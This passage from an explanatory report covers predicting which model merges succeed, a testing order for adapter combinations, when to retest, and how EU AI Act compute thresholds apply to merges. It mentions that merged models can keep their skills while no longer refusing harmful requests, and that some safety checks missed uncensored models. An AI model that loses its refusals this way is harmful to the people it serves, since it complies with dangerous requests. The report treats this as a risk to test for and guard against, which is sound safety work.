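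All seven advantages were below one point, and the study reports no significance tests. The comparisons also reuse the same trained models, so they are not independent. The students may have had an advantage because their task vectors were shorter, which should reduce interference. On the smaller base model, the students' vectors were 60% as long as the teachers' for mathematics and 69% for code. The researchers did not compare students and teachers at equal vector length when merging across subjects.

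Results from Zhou, Han and colleagues suggest that a component's own score is a poor guide to how well it will merge. On Qwen3-4B, a code teacher scored 37.5% and its student 37.2%, but a TIES merge of the two scored 41.2%. They attribute the gain to complementary updates. However, a TIES merge of the same code teacher with teachers for four other subjects also scored 41.2% on code, so the gain may not have required anything the student had learned.

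Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, tested predictors on many more combinations. They fine-tuned CLIP for 20 image tasks and merged all 190 pairs of the resulting models with five merging rules. They calculated 28 measures for each pair before merging. They fitted a weighted sum of these measures to the results for pairs among 19 of the tasks, then used it to predict the results for pairs that included the twentieth.

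The predictions correlated with the merged models' accuracy at between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the merging rule and the version of CLIP. The measures therefore account for roughly 20–49% of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation). The most useful measures compared the gradients of the two models' losses, which requires only ten examples per task. Leaving out the lengths, distances and angles of the task vectors lowered the average correlation by only about 0.01.

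Fitting such a predictor requires the results of many merges, so it would not help a company with its first 190 pairs. When the company adds another adapter, the predictor could rank the 20 new pairs. The company would need a separate predictor for each merging rule, because pairs that merge well under one rule may fail under another.

Weight measurements were also poor predictors in language models. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* reports that conflicts between weights barely tracked failed merges, while differences between the models' hidden states (their internal activations) tracked them closely. Song and Zheng therefore suggest checking hidden states first. The CLIP results support this only in part, because activation measures improved predictions for one version of CLIP but made almost no difference for the other.

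The base model's existing knowledge may be a better guide. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) collected 639 adapters for a small Llama model, each correcting one factual error. They merged each adapter with random sets of others and checked whether the correction survived. Corrections survived more often when the base model had already assigned the right answer almost as much probability as the wrong answer it favoured. The size of an adapter's weight changes correlated only weakly with survival (0.10).

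Rahamim and colleagues also conclude that an adapter's partners matter little. That would make testing much easier, because a company with 20 adapters could assess each one instead of all 190 pairs. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues dispute the conclusion. The experiment by Rahamim and colleagues is weak evidence for it, because the adapters they followed had survived every earlier merge with random partners and so were likely to survive with new partners from the same collection.

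None of these five studies checked its predictor against safety results. They measured accuracy and other task scores, but a merged model can keep every skill and still stop refusing harmful requests. Two of the weight measurements discussed earlier do concern safety, but overlap with a safety subspace missed some uncensored models, and the evidence on size imbalance from Choudhary and colleagues comes from one pair of tasks. The finding about base knowledge may also apply to refusals. If a base model is already close to complying with a request, a component that makes it comply may still do so after merging weakens that component. Rahamim and colleagues did not test refusals, so this is only a hypothesis.

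### An order for testing

Because these predictors are so weak, it makes sense to start with the combinations that people will actually load. A company can find these in its server logs or, before launch, in the choices its product offers. It should also include rare combinations if a failure would be especially serious, such as a medical adapter combined with one that lets the model send messages. The company then tests each combination with the protocol for a single system.

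The next combinations to test are those with measurable signs of risk, such as a large difference in length between task vectors, high overlap with a safety subspace, very different hidden states, or a part that has already removed much of the base model's refusal margin. Measuring the refusal margin requires running the parts, but it tests refusal directly. A few trial merges can also help, since Dai and colleagues found that final results were poor when many early merges produced gibberish.

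The remaining tests should go to a random sample of the other combinations, because the flags will miss some failures. Suppose the company tests 59 random triples and all of them pass. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the triples are faulty, provided each test would have caught a fault. Up to 56 of the 1,140 triples could still be faulty, so the sample gives an estimate of the overall risk but does not clear any untested triple.

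A random sample also shows whether the flags work. If flagged combinations fail no more often than random ones, the company can drop the flags and test other combinations instead. This comparison would be a small validation of the flags on safety results, which the published predictors have not had.

Where a failure would be serious, the company should run only the combinations it has tested. The server can keep a list of approved combinations, with the exact base model, parts and coefficients, and use a single approved adapter when somebody requests any other combination. In a routed system, the designer can limit the router to a few tested paths, as MERGE does. A developer who publishes adapters for download can't control which combinations people run, and can only test the likely ones and publish the results, including the failures.

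### When to test again

A test result applies to the exact system that the tester ran. Even a small change of coefficient can matter, as the toxicity scores from Hu and colleagues showed. The following changes call for new tests:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New release of the base model | Every part and every approved combination |
| New adapter | The adapter alone and the combinations that include it (20 new pairs for a twenty-first adapter) |
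| Retrained or replaced adapter | The adapter alone and the combinations that include it (19 of the 190 pairs) |
| New coefficient, merging rule or random seed | Every combination that uses it |
| New router, or a different number of modules per layer | The whole routed system |
| Further training or compression after merging | The final model |
| New prompt template, reasoning setting, numerical precision or server software | A fixed set of core questions, then the full test if the answers shift by more than the usual noise |
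| New group of users or new purpose | The combinations they will load, with questions from the new setting |

Adding a twenty-first adapter doubles the number of subsets, but most of the new ones will never run. The approved list keeps the work manageable because the company only has to test the new combinations it wants to allow.

### Modified models under European law

European rules don't necessarily treat a merge as a new model. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

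*EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, says that downstream modifiers (people who change somebody else's model) become providers if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such an effect when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model.

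Merging falls far below these thresholds. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion word pieces takes about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per word piece. A third of that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Merging two fully fine-tuned versions of the model by task arithmetic takes about six operations per weight, or $4.8 \times 10^{10}$, which is five trillion times less than that third. Even if the modification included training 20 adapters on 10 million word pieces each, the total would be about 25,000 times too small.

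A compute threshold alone would therefore miss almost every merge of adapters. The broader wording about a significant change might still cover a merge that made a model much more dangerous, but a modifier who checks only the compute would have no reason to look for such a change.

The threshold does not apply to a company that merges its own models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by another law firm, explains that later development by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider's existing duties still apply.

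Crossing the threshold would also have limited consequences for most modifiers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, their documentation, training-data summary and copyright policy need to cover only the modification. But someone who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. Providers of openly licensed models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties, under certain conditions.

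The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says its approach may change. It may eventually use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A similar test for modifications could compare the original and merged models on the same questions. This would catch a merge that doubled the rate of harmful answers, even if the merge took little compute.
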